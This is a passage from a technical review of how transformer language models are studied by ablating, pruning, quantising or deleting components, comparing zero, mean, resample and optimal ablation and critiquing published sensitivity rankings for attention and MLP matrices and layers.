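The replacements also differ because most modules' outputs vary from text to text. Suppose a module adds a number with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over texts to the model's score for the right answer, and nothing else in the model reacts to the ablation. The average squared change in the score is then $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ for zero ablation, $\sigma^2$ for mean ablation and $2\sigma^2$ for resample ablation. Resampling gives twice the variance because the original and its replacement vary independently.

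| What the module adds | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or 6, equally often | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 |

So zeroing does the most damage when a module's average output is large, and resampling does the most when the average is near zero. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) derives the same relation for transformer modules, assuming that the model's output responds roughly linearly. The paper subtracts the zeroing score from the resampling score. A positive result means that wrong content does more harm than no content, and the paper concludes that the module passes on information specific to the prompt.

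Mean ablation isn't always safe either. If a module outputs only 4 or 6, the mean is 5, a value it never outputs, and later layers may not handle it sensibly. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), which used both zero and mean ablation, warns that an unusual zero can itself send a strong signal, and cites an argument that means can take the model outside its normal range.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can hurt. Deletion is the loss of the information that the module supplied about this input. Spoofing is the arrival of false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in training. They argue that importance should mean deletion only. Every replacement that ignores the current input deletes all of the module's information, so the one with the lowest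 loss must contain the least spoofing. That gives their definition:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is the prediction with the module's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss between the two predictions.

No replacement value chosen independently of the current input can give a lower expected loss than the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant. Resample ablation draws its value at random, so its expected loss is an average over the losses of the constants drawn, which can't be lower than the loss of the best one.

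There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the module's mean output and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out examples no longer falls.

Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small, using prompts that the model must complete with the correct one of two names ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to"). For the median head or MLP, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By their reasoning, spoofing accounted for nearly nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation in a typical module.

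The order of the modules also changed with the replacement method. As a reference, Li and Janson used a form of resampling that takes the output from the same sentence with different names. Optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with this reference, compared with about 0.83 for resample and mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. The reference only exists for tasks where one can write such paired sentences, which is one reason to want a method that works without them.

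A low loss under optimal ablation is weak evidence about other texts, because the constant is fitted to one task. For example, if every right answer is a name, the best constant may just make the model more likely to output names. The constant also has to be fitted again for every module, so a full profile takes much longer than it does with zeroing.

### How much the replacement changes the result

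*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) tries to cut GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs for one task. In the main example, the task is to predict the third letter of an acronym such as "CEO". The procedure works from the last layer to the first, ablating one head or MLP at a time. It removes that component permanently if the KL divergence from the original model rises by less than a threshold.

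Zero ablation could remove only about 20% of the weights (excluding embeddings) before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, leaving 2 of the 144 heads and all the MLPs. When the procedure was allowed to remove MLPs as well, one run cut 66% of the weights and kept 83.6% accuracy. Five repetitions at a similar size averaged 78.6%.

García-Carrasco and colleagues explain this by arguing that zeros are more likely to push later layers outside their usual inputs, as in the example of the constant head. This is plausible, but the choice of prompts is probably a second reason. They computed the means from prompts of the same task, so the replacement can retain whatever those prompts have in common, including the fact that they contain an unfinished acronym. A mean over general text would be a harder test. Mean ablation can still be a legitimate way to compress a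 model for one task, since a fixed vector takes almost no storage.

Zeroing can also make a result look better than it should. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components that seemed to produce a prediction and replaced everything else. The share of predictions that survived varied by thirty points depending on whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a resample. Zero gave the highest share because some of the replaced components lower the right answer's score, and zeroing them can raise that score above its level in the intact model. When the test instead replaced only the components that seemed to produce the prediction, the choice of replacement changed the result by only seven points.

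Other comparisons are mixed. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) got closely matching results from zero and mean ablation for operations on two strings of text, but not for operations on one. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), the new method still needed fewer connections than its rivals in the main GPT-2 small comparison when zeros replaced means.

Guo and colleagues' work is the most informative here because it compares three replacements on the same prompts. They took 500 prompts about facts, such as who owns a company, and measured the margin between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one. They then replaced the output of each of GPT-2 small's 24 sublayers at the last token. For a sublayer, with $Y$ the intact margin and $Y'$ the margin after the replacement, the score is

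$$\text{ST} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y')^2\right]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}$$

The MLP of layer 0, the first layer, scored highest under all three replacements, with 0.170 for outputs swapped in from similar prompts, 0.103 for means and about 0.078 for zeros. Mean ablation did more damage than zeroing in these figures, although Guo and colleagues call it the gentler kind of deletion. The attention sublayer of layer 9 scored lower, but the proportional gap was wider, since its score of 0.027 for means was about three times the roughly 0.009 for zeros. So one can't assume that zeroing always exaggerates.

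The agreement on first place also depends on the score. When Guo and colleagues reranked the sublayers by the average drop in the margin under zero ablation, the MLP of layer 0 fell to ninth. This is probably because a rise on one prompt cancels a fall on another in an average drop, whereas a squared change counts rises and falls alike. In this experiment, the choice of score mattered more than the choice of replacement.

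To check the rankings, they kept only the top-ranked sublayers and zeroed the rest. The intact model got 91.2% of the prompts right. With two sublayers left, the model got 70.0% right when they were chosen by swap score, 57.4% when chosen by average drop, and 59.5% on average when chosen at random. With four sublayers, however, the ranking by average drop did slightly better (78.0% against 75.4%), and with eight the two rankings did equally well. The swap score is therefore clearly better on accuracy only when two sublayers are kept.

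### Whether later attention may respond

Ablating a head changes the residual stream, which later heads use to compute their queries and keys, so those heads may attend to different tokens. An experimenter can allow or prevent this shift in attention, and *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes both procedures.

In full ablation, the experimenter sets the head's output to zero and lets everything after it run as usual. In pattern-preserving ablation, the experimenter first runs the model intact and records every head's attention weights. The experimenter then runs the same text again with the chosen head ablated and makes all the other heads use the recorded weights. Later value vectors and MLPs still depend on the altered residual stream, so the ablation can change what later heads copy but not which positions they copy from.

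The difference between the two results shows how much of the damage depends on later attention being disrupted. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* reports similar results from the two procedures, which suggests that little of the damage came from this disruption for the heads tested there. The results could also be similar because two effects cancel, since using recorded weights blocks both harmful changes in attention and helpful ones, including some self-repair.

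Pattern-preserving ablation doesn't suit every question. If an experimenter zeroes a head's query matrix but restores its recorded attention weights, the ablation has no effect. A pruned model in use has no intact copy to take attention weights from, so pruning always does the same damage as full ablation.

### Which loss to report

Perplexity on general text averages over many kinds of prediction, so it hardly changes when the ablated module serves one narrow ability. Task accuracy measures that ability directly, but it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. If an ablation cuts the right answer's margin over the next best answer from 5 to 0.5 on every question, accuracy stays at 100%. KL divergence detects this change, but it also counts changes that don't matter to the user. García-Carrasco and colleagues chose KL divergence because it works for any task with a one-token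 answer and generally gives more robust results.

All of these measures are usually averages over many tokens, so ablations with very different effects can produce the same result. Suppose one ablation adds 0.1 nats to the loss on each of 1,000 tokens, and another adds 10 nats on ten of them and nothing on the rest. Both raise the average loss by 0.1 nats and perplexity by about 10.5%, but the second divides the probability of the correct token by about 22,000 in those ten cases. Reporting the average loss increase over the worst-affected 1% of tokens alongside the overall average would distinguish the two, because that increase is 0.1 nats for the first ablation and 10 nats for the second.

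Something similar happens in Guo and colleagues' data when they split the prompts by kind of fact. The layer 0 MLP's swap score averages 0.176 across these groups, but it is 0.93 for prompts about who owns something and 0.57 for prompts about occupations. Only half of the 22 kinds of fact score above 0.10. Some groups may have as few as ten prompts, so the individual scores are rough, but the average clearly describes few of the groups well.

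### Dividing by the number of weights

Ablating a larger module removes more weights, which can raise its sensitivity score. In GPT-2 small, an attention sublayer has 2.36 million weights and an MLP has 4.72 million. The layer 0 MLP is 3.8 times as sensitive as the layer 9 attention sublayer by Guo and colleagues' mean-ablation scores, but only 1.9 times as sensitive per weight.

When two modules differ more in size, measuring sensitivity per weight instead of overall can reverse their order. In Qwen3-1.7B, the value matrix of one layer has 2.1 million weights, and the up-projection, which maps the stream into the MLP, has 12.6 million. Suppose damaging the value matrix raises the loss by 0.004 and damaging the up-projection raises it by 0.012 (both figures are invented). The up-projection is then three times as sensitive overall, but the value matrix is twice as sensitive per weight.

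This affects how to read two recent studies of 4-bit number formats, which store weights so coarsely that rounding damages the model. *Diagnosing FP4 inference* (2026) found that the MLP's up- and down-projections were the most sensitive matrices at every model size tested, and that the attention matrices were much less sensitive. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models in Nvidia's NVFP4 format. They identified the attention value matrix as the sensitive one in Qwen3-1.7B, and the attention output matrix in GLA-1.3B, a model with linear attention.

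The two studies also differ in their models and in whether the rounding happens during or after training, so matrix size alone may not fully explain why they disagree. But readers can compare such rankings only if they know whether the scores are totals or per weight. Dong and colleagues want to know which matrices to keep in higher precision. A per-weight score suits that purpose because protecting a small matrix takes little memory, whereas someone who plans to delete a whole matrix needs the total.

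Dividing damage by the number of weights removed makes sense only if damage grows in proportion to that number, but zeroing half a matrix rarely does half the damage. In models with shared keys, such as Llama 3 8B, the division also raises the key matrix's score relative to the query matrix's simply because the key matrix is smaller. Removing the same number of weights from each matrix is an alternative, but it also treats matrices unequally. Removing 2.1 million weights would empty the value matrix of Qwen3-1.7B and leave five sixths of the up-projection in place.

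### Matched controls

If removing thirty heads ruins an ability, removing any other thirty might have done the same. A matched control tests this by removing a random set of the same size from the same layers. The layers have to match because depth alone can decide the outcome. For example, a random set that includes heads from layer 0 may be very damaging.

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used the weights of GPT-2 small to calculate how strongly each head's output aligns with what each later head reads, then grouped the 144 heads into communities by these alignments. One community of thirty heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next.

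To test whether this community of thirty heads is responsible for copying, Wang fed the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat of them. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so the drop in loss from the first block to the second measures copying alone. Replacing the thirty heads' outputs with their means removed 94.7% of that drop. Doing the same to five control sets, each with as many heads in each layer as the community, removed a median of 1.9%.

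That is a very large gap, and Wang found the community from the weights without using the copying test. Five controls would be too few for smaller gaps, because even a module set with no special role has a one in six chance of doing more damage than all five random sets. With nineteen controls, that chance falls to one in twenty.

Controls matched by layer are sometimes impossible. In the larger of Wang's six models, which go up to Pythia-2.8B, a community can contain more than half of the heads in a layer, which leaves too few in that layer for a separate set of the same size. Wang also reports controls matched on overall size, but these aren't matched by layer.

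Control ablations can also do damage. In a second experiment, Wang compared deleting two chosen directions from the residual stream with deleting two random ones. In GPT-2 small, deleting the chosen directions destroyed 92.3% of copying, while deleting random ones destroyed 0.2%. In GPT-Neo-125M, deleting two random directions destroyed 60–98%, so Wang left that model out of the comparison. This exclusion is reasonable, but it limits the finding to models that tolerate random deletions.

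The same experiment shows why a targeted measure should be paired with a general one. In GPT-2 small, deleting the chosen directions raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, which is serious. In Pythia-2.8B, it removed 85.9% of copying but also raised the loss on ordinary text by 9.7 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the model had lost nearly all its ability to predict text, and the drop in copying is no evidence that the two directions serve copying specifically. The comparison with random directions doesn't resolve this, because they match the chosen ones in number but not in how much of the residual stream's content they carry.

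Guo and colleagues ran a different kind of control that replaced the layer 0 MLP's output with random noise. The noise scored 0.101, while outputs from similar prompts scored 0.181 in the main run. Any foreign vector might therefore cause a good part of the swap effect.

### A checklist for published profiles

- Which weights or outputs did the experimenters remove, and did the biases stay in place?
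- What did they write in place of the missing output? If it was a mean or a fitted constant, which texts did it come from?
- Could later heads change their attention in response?
- Does the ranking hold on a second measure, or with a different summary of the same measure?
- Does the damage fall evenly on the text, or on a few tokens or one kind of question?
- Are the scores totals or per weight, and does the study give the size of each module?
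- How many matched controls were there, how much damage did each one do, and did any share modules with the set under test?
- Did the experimenters choose the modules on the same texts that they used to test them?

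## Ranking the modules within a layer

The first modules researchers ranked this way were attention heads, which are numerous and easy to switch off separately. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads one at a time from a trained translation model. Of the 96 heads in its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, only 8 changed translation quality significantly when removed alone, and removing 4 of those 8 improved it. When many heads were removed together, the translation model could lose only about 20% of its heads, and the language model BERT about 40%, before performance suffered noticeably.

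Voita and colleagues (2019) pruned much further in an English–Russian translation model, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads and losing 0.15 points of BLEU, a translation score that runs from 0 to 100. But they kept training the model while a penalty switched heads off, so the surviving weights could adapt. Their result shows how few heads a model can manage with, but it doesn't measure how much a finished model depends on the heads it has.

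Later work has mostly supported the finding that many heads are redundant, and Rivière and Trott cite several supporting studies up to 2024. Researchers now test particular abilities, such as copying a repeated passage, because a head that serves one narrow ability barely affects average translation quality.

Rivière and Trott did this for word senses, in the Pythia experiment that zeroed $W_Q$ and $W_K$. To find candidate heads, they measured how strongly each head attended from an ambiguous word ("lamb") to the word that settles its meaning ("marinated") across training checkpoints. They looked for heads whose attention rose as the model got better at telling senses apart. In Pythia-14M, they found two such heads in layer 3 and used two other heads in the same layer as controls.

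The intact 14M model's representations explain only 15% of the variation in human judgements ($R^2$ = 0.15). Averaged over training, zeroing the chosen heads lowered $R^2$ by 0.03 more than zeroing the controls did. In Pythia-410M, where the intact $R^2$ is 0.52, the difference was only 0.001 when averaged over layers, and there was none in layer 24, whose representations match human judgements best. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads overlap in function with the ones they removed. Later layers may also compensate for the loss, since the damage was clearest in the first twelve layers.

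A ranking of heads holds for only one checkpoint. Of the two 14M heads, one mattered more early in training and the other mattered more later. A ranking also doesn't show whether a head is specific to the task. When Rivière and Trott put "kind of" between the adjective and the noun, the head that mattered later attended mainly to "of". It seems to attend to the previous word whatever that word is, which helps when an adjective comes right before its noun.

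### Whole attention and MLP sublayers

Removing whole sublayers gives a much clearer ranking than removing heads, and MLPs come out as the more important kind. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention sublayers from each of five models. To choose the order, they ran eight sequences of 2,048 tokens through the model and scored each attention sublayer by how much it changed its input:

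$$\text{importance} = 1 - \cos(\text{input}, \text{output})$$

Sublayers were removed in order of score, starting with the lowest. On ARC Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, accuracy fell as follows.

| Attention sublayers removed | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.3% | 76.0% | 74.2% | 71.5% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 78.1% | 56.4% |
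| Mistral 7B | 80.9% | 80.4% | 79.8% | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.5% | 81.1% | 77.8% | 63.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.5% | 76.5% | 73.5% | 63.5% | 54.2% |

Mistral has 32 layers, so it lost a quarter of its attention sublayers, and its score fell by about one percentage point. Tropeano and colleagues did not remove MLPs because earlier work had shown that doing so badly hurts performance. They cite Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), who tested Mistral on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question. Accuracy stayed above 60% with up to 12 attention sublayers removed. Removing 4 MLPs brought it below 30%, and removing 12 brought it below the 25% expected from guessing. They also cite He and colleagues (2026), who removed either 8 attention sublayers or 8 MLPs and averaged accuracy over several tasks. Mistral fell from 70.3% to 69.7% without the attention sublayers and to 53.4% without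 the MLPs. For a Llama model that started at 68.2%, the figures were 68.1% and 61.9%.

MLPs are also bigger, so size could explain part of this gap. In Mistral 7B, an attention sublayer has about 42 million weights and an MLP about 176 million, so 12 attention sublayers contain fewer weights than 4 MLPs. But size doesn't explain the whole gap, because in He and colleagues' figures for Mistral, removing MLPs lowered accuracy 28 times as much as removing attention, and nearly 7 times as much per weight removed.

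The procedure picks the attention sublayers that change their input least, so the result doesn't show that attention in general is dispensable. Tropeano and colleagues found that early attention sublayers tend to score as more important, especially in Mistral and Llama. Removing 12 at random would probably do more damage.

*Reduced Matrix Multiplication* (Lan, Li and Zhou, 2026) reduces computation without selecting particular layers. When the model multiplies a matrix of activations $A$ by another matrix $B$, the method keeps only the columns of $A$ with the largest values for the current input, together with the matching rows of $B$. Across models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the paper reports that attention tolerates this much better than MLPs do. Even so, keeping half of each product on the attention side of Llama 3.1 8B lowered average accuracy on five question sets from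 69.8% to 59.8%. That is a far larger drop than Mistral's with 8 attention sublayers removed, though the models and tests differ. A plausible reason is that halving every product also affects the attention sublayers that a selective method would leave intact.

### What accuracy misses when attention goes

Tropeano and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a pruned model that still answers correctly has changed in other ways. They first looked at explanations from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which alter the input and use the changes in the model's answer to estimate how much each word contributed. An explanation is faithful if the words it highlights are the ones the model relied on. They used two tests of faithfulness, each averaged over the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

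- Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted tokens are removed. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted tokens remain. Lower is better.

Comprehensiveness usually fell as Tropeano and colleagues removed more attention sublayers, and its changes often did not track accuracy. Removing four of them from Mistral raised its accuracy on SST-2, a set of film reviews, from 68.9% to 76.9%. Comprehensiveness for LIME fell from 0.110 to 0.042, a worse score, and sufficiency fell from 0.126 to 0.006, a better one. The researchers point out that both scores are differences in confidence, so a model that simply becomes less confident will tend to score lower on both. Such falls are therefore weak evidence that explanations have become less faithful.

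Llama 3's results on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) are harder to explain that way. Removing one attention sublayer left accuracy at 82%, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088 while sufficiency rose from 0.127 to 0.349. Both scores worsened, and a general loss of confidence would not push them in opposite directions. Removing four sublayers brought both scores nearly back to normal (0.342 and 0.125). This recovery suggests that the scores are unstable, so a single measurement can mislead.

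Removing attention also affected calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right, the gap is 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of this gap across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence and weighted by group size. Removing attention generally increased the error in Mistral and Llama. In Qwen3, the error fell on sentiment tasks, possibly because confidence and accuracy dropped together, which can narrow the gap even though the model is worse.

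The accuracy figures for some of these tasks can be misleading. Llama 2 scores 49.4% on SST-2 before any pruning and 49.1% at every reported pruning depth. SST-2 has two options, so the model started at about chance and its accuracy had little room to fall.

### GPT-2's matrices under severe compression

In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) divided the attention weights of GPT-2 small into a query, a key and a value matrix for each head, which gives the model 39 matrices per layer and 468 in total. They then compressed all matrices of one type, in all 12 layers at once, and measured perplexity on 2,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The intact model's perplexity was 23.0. The last two columns are calculated from the perplexities and GPT-2's dimensions.

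| Matrix type | Perplexity after compression | Rise in loss (nats) | Weights per layer (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP matrix | 34,419 | 7.3 | 2.36 |
| Query | 22,194 | 6.9 | 0.59 |
| Key | 9,154 | 6.0 | 0.59 |
| Second MLP matrix | 3,836 | 5.1 | 2.36 |
| Attention output | 1,225 | 4.0 | 0.59 |
| Value | 764 | 3.5 | 0.59 |

Basu and colleagues use "sparsity=5%" to mean that 5% of the weights are kept, which this report would call 95% sparsity. Their method retains the largest k% of weights, and the error falls as k rises. An earlier version of the paper lists 50% as the gentle setting and 1% as the extreme one. That version also compares GPT-2 small "at just 5% sparsity" with Mistral 7B at 90% and calls GPT-2 11,600 times more sensitive. The ratio is not a fair comparison, because GPT-2 had lost a larger share of the weights in question.

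A second step in this setting replaces what is left of each matrix with a rank-16 approximation, whose outputs can vary in only 16 independent directions. One head's query matrix has at most 64 such directions, so it keeps a quarter. The first MLP matrix has up to 768 and keeps 2%, so some of the MLP's lead may come from this step. The comparison between Q, K and V is more reliable because those matrices all have the same shape.

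Perplexity also makes the differences look bigger than they are. Between first and last place, the increase in perplexity differs 46-fold, but the increase in loss differs only about twofold. All six compressed models are badly broken, and with this much damage, compressing more can even give a lower perplexity than compressing less. Compressing the first MLP matrix in only the fragile first layer, at the milder rank of 32, gave a perplexity of 459,927, thirteen times the figure for compressing that matrix in every layer. (Uniform guessing among GPT-2's tokens would give about 50,000.) The order of neighbouring modules in the table therefore means little. When Basu and colleagues repeated the test on 51,200 tokens, Q moved slightly ahead of the first MLP matrix.

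The last-place ranking of value (V) is more robust. V also ranked last in the longer test and in GPT-2 Medium, and it still ranks last by increase in perplexity per weight. Query (Q) ranks first by that measure.

### The same ranking with a better pruning score

Basu and colleagues report that sensitivity varies roughly 600-fold among the components of a layer under naive pruning, but only 3- to 7-fold under Wanda, which accounts for the size of each weight's input. They don't break down the 600-fold figure, so it is unclear which components it compares. The figure matches neither the 46-fold range above nor the five orders of magnitude they report when they also compare across layers.

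Their earlier version does show how much the score can matter. They removed half the weights in GPT-2 small's first MLP matrices, and perplexity rose by 438 with a simplified score that uses no sample texts, compared with 5.43 with activation-aware scoring. Most of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from removing the wrong weights.

The same version has a comparison for Mistral 7B, again with half the weights of one matrix type removed. The sizes come from Mistral's published dimensions.

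| Matrix type | Weights per layer (millions) | Perplexity rise, simplified score | Perplexity rise, activation-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP down-projection | 58.7 | 1.61 | 0.43 |
| MLP gate | 58.7 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| MLP up-projection | 58.7 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Value | 4.2 | 14.31 | 0.16 |
| Attention output | 16.8 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Query | 16.8 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Key | 4.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Changing only the score moves V from first place to fourth. The exact figures are uncertain, because the same version elsewhere gives V a rise of 2.45. Activation-aware scoring also produces a range of around 40-fold here, much wider than 3- to 7-fold, although rounding makes the smallest entry imprecise.

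Basu and colleagues concluded from these tests that MLP matrices are more sensitive than attention matrices whatever the pruning method. That conclusion is too strong, because V is the most sensitive matrix under the simplified score, and in GPT-2 small, pruning the combined Q, K and V matrix did more damage than pruning either MLP matrix, even with activation-aware scoring. The MLP matrices in Mistral are also much larger, and per weight, V is about five times as sensitive as the down-projection under the better score.

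The current version of the paper places less emphasis on a fixed order. It reports that the ranking reverses between architectures, and that shifting sparsity from sensitive to less sensitive matrices within a layer did not help in any model tested. If the real differences in sensitivity are only a few-fold, there is little to gain from such a shift.

### Rounding one attention matrix at a time

In *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity*, Dewage, Pensky and De Silva (2026) quantised one attention matrix in one layer at a time in nine open models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Quantising means storing weights with few bits by rounding them to a coarse grid. At 3 bits, their basic method takes each group of 128 weights, divides the largest absolute value by three to get a step size $s$, and rounds every weight to a multiple of $s$ between $-3s$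 and $3s$. If that largest value is 0.30, the step is 0.10, so a weight of 0.14 becomes 0.10 and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero.

They recorded the change in perplexity each time, then added up the increases for each type of matrix. These are each type's share of the total increase.

| Model | Q | K | V | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 14% | 19% | 48% | 19% |
| Llama 1 7B | 12% | 12% | 51% | 25% |
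| Llama 2 7B | 13% | 12% | 50% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 8% | 42% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | 16% | 41% | 29% |
| OPT-1.3B | 12% | 39% | 34% | 14% |
| OPT-6.7B | 28% | 16% | 44% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12% | 15% | 32% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 13% | 38% | 37% |

V contributes most in seven of the nine models, K in OPT-1.3B and O in Qwen2.5-1.5B. V also contributes more than Q in all nine. Some margins are narrow, such as V's one-point lead over O in Qwen2.5-7B. The modules also differ in size in the newer models, which share value heads between query heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, O has six times as many weights as V, so V contributes much more per weight.

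Dewage and colleagues repeated the test on seven models with a different method, GPTQ, which uses sample texts to choose the rounding so that errors offset each other. The leading matrix stayed the same in five models. O replaced V in Llama 2, and V replaced O in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Dewage and colleagues report that the type of matrix explains between 1% and 34% of the variation in damage, depending on the model, and that the layer it is in explains between 15% and 36%. Layer explains more than type in seven of the nine models. But a model with 32 layers gives only 128 measurements, four per layer. Sorting 128 random numbers into 32 groups would explain about 24% of their variation by chance, and sorting them into four groups would explain about 2%. Compared with these chance levels, type does much better in eight of the nine models, while layer does clearly better in only a few.

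They also asked whether they could predict the damage without running the model. The relative size of the rounding error, $\|W - W_q\| / \|W\|$, typically explained only about 4% of the variation in damage among matrices of the same type. Weighting each squared error by the typical squared size of its input, much as Wanda does for pruning, raised the figure for V from 6% to 20% but barely raised it for the other three types.

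### Why V comes last in one study and first in the other

Dewage and colleagues' ranking of rounding damage can't predict what happens when someone deletes a matrix. In Llama 1, rounding $W_V$ does twice the damage of rounding $W_O$, yet zeroing all of either matrix has the same effect, apart from biases. The ranking is more informative about light pruning. If a matrix's weights follow a normal distribution, 3-bit rounding sets roughly a third of them to zero and gives a total error of about 27% of the matrix's size, about the same as removing the smallest half of the weights. Keeping only the largest 5%, as Basu and colleagues did with GPT-2, gives an error of about 85%, even before the rank-16 step.

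Both studies include Mistral 7B. In that model, V ranks first among the attention matrices and O second, with Q and K behind, under both rounding and activation-aware pruning. The conflict is therefore between GPT-2 under severe compression and larger models under milder damage, not simply between rounding and pruning.

The cause could be GPT-2's design, the severity of the compression, or the pruning score. Basu and colleagues' activation-aware test of GPT-2 small can't separate these causes because it pruned Q, K and V together as one matrix.

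Dewage and colleagues suggest that softmax damps errors in Q and K, whereas errors in V go straight into the head's output. They didn't test this, but the two invented heads from earlier show how it could work. In the working head, a 10% error in the top score changes the output from 7.11 to 6.69, or 6%, while a 10% error in the value changes it by 10%. In the idling head, lowering the top score by 10% changes the output only from 0.08 to 0.13. But the damping fails for large errors. If the idling head's scores all fall to zero, its output jumps to 3.0, whereas erasing its values changes almost nothing. This would explain why Q matters little under 3-bit rounding but a great deal when 95% of its weights are removed, at least in a model with many idling heads.

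Damping by softmax can't be the whole explanation, though. Errors in O and V both bypass softmax, yet ablating O does half as much damage as ablating V in Llama 1 and Llama 2, where the two matrices are the same size. Errors in Q and K both pass through softmax, so damping doesn't obviously explain why ablating K does three times as much damage as ablating Q in OPT-1.3B. Dewage and colleagues mention biases and position encoding as possible causes of such differences between models.

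A direct test would add increasingly large errors to the Q and V matrices of one model, with the same relative error in each, to see whether Q eventually becomes more sensitive than V. GPT-2 small would be a good choice because Dewage and colleagues did not include it, and Basu and colleagues have already measured it at the severe end of the error range.

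## Measuring sensitivity layer by layer

A matrix's position in the network can matter more than its type. In GPT-2 small, compressing the first MLP matrix of layer 0 destroys the model, but compressing the same matrix in any layer from layer 3 onwards does almost no damage. To map such differences, an experimenter removes one layer, runs the model on a fixed set of texts, records the damage, and restores the layer before removing the next. Most papers number layers from zero, so the last layer of a 32-layer model is layer 31.

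### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues did the most detailed work of this kind, testing two kinds of change to each model. In a deletion, the residual stream skips one whole layer, including its attention, MLP and normalisation. A swap reverses the order of two adjacent layers, such as running layer 4 before layer 3. They ran the altered models on a million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and compared the predictions with those of the intact model.

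The main deletion and swap results cover four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (410 million to 6.9 billion). Other parts of the study add Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, bringing the total to sixteen models with 12 to 48 layers.

All the models tolerated changes to their middle layers well. Lad and colleagues report that models keep 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining, by which they mean top-1 agreement with the intact model. The flip rate is therefore 5–28%, which is mild for the loss of a whole layer. This range can't include the first layer, because removing or swapping it was catastrophic in every model, regardless of size or family. The predictions then had very high entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability over many tokens instead of repeating a single one.

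The last layers are sensitive too, but less consistently. In some models, swapping the final two layers was about as destructive as changing the first layer, but in GPT-2 models the swap left predictions mostly unchanged.

In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. The residual connection helps to explain this. If two neighbouring layers add $f$ and $g$ to the stream, the three versions of the model compute:

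$$\text{intact: } h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))$$
$$\text{swapped: } h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))$$
$$\text{first of the two deleted: } h + g(h)$$

The swapped model still has both contributions but computes each from a different input. If $f$ and $g$ are small compared with $h$, those inputs barely change, so the swap has little effect. Deletion removes $f$ completely. Lad and colleagues take the result as a sign that some middle-layer operations can run in either order.

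Deleting layers from a larger model gives a similar profile. Basu and colleagues removed single layers from Llama 2 7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 when intact. For 21 of the 31 layers tested, removal raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Removing layer 12 raised it by only 0.22, or about 0.04 nats of loss, while removing layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic.

### Why the first layer is different

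Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. The embedding table gives each token a fixed vector, and the first layer converts that vector into the form that all later layers learned to use. Without the first layer, they argue, the rest of the network receives inputs unlike any it was trained on.

The result of swapping layers 0 and 1 supports this account. Both layers still run, but layer 1 receives the raw embeddings, and the model fails. So layer 1 can't do the conversion itself, and running layer 0 afterward doesn't repair the damage. When layer 0 is deleted, the residual connection still carries the token's identity to later layers in the embedding, but in a form they can't use.

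Basu and colleagues found that layer 0 of GPT-2 small makes the residual stream vector about eleven times longer. Layer 1's input therefore normally consists mostly of layer 0's output, with a small contribution from the original embedding. If layer 0 is removed, normalisation scales the embedding up to the standard size, and layer 1 processes it as if it were the full signal.

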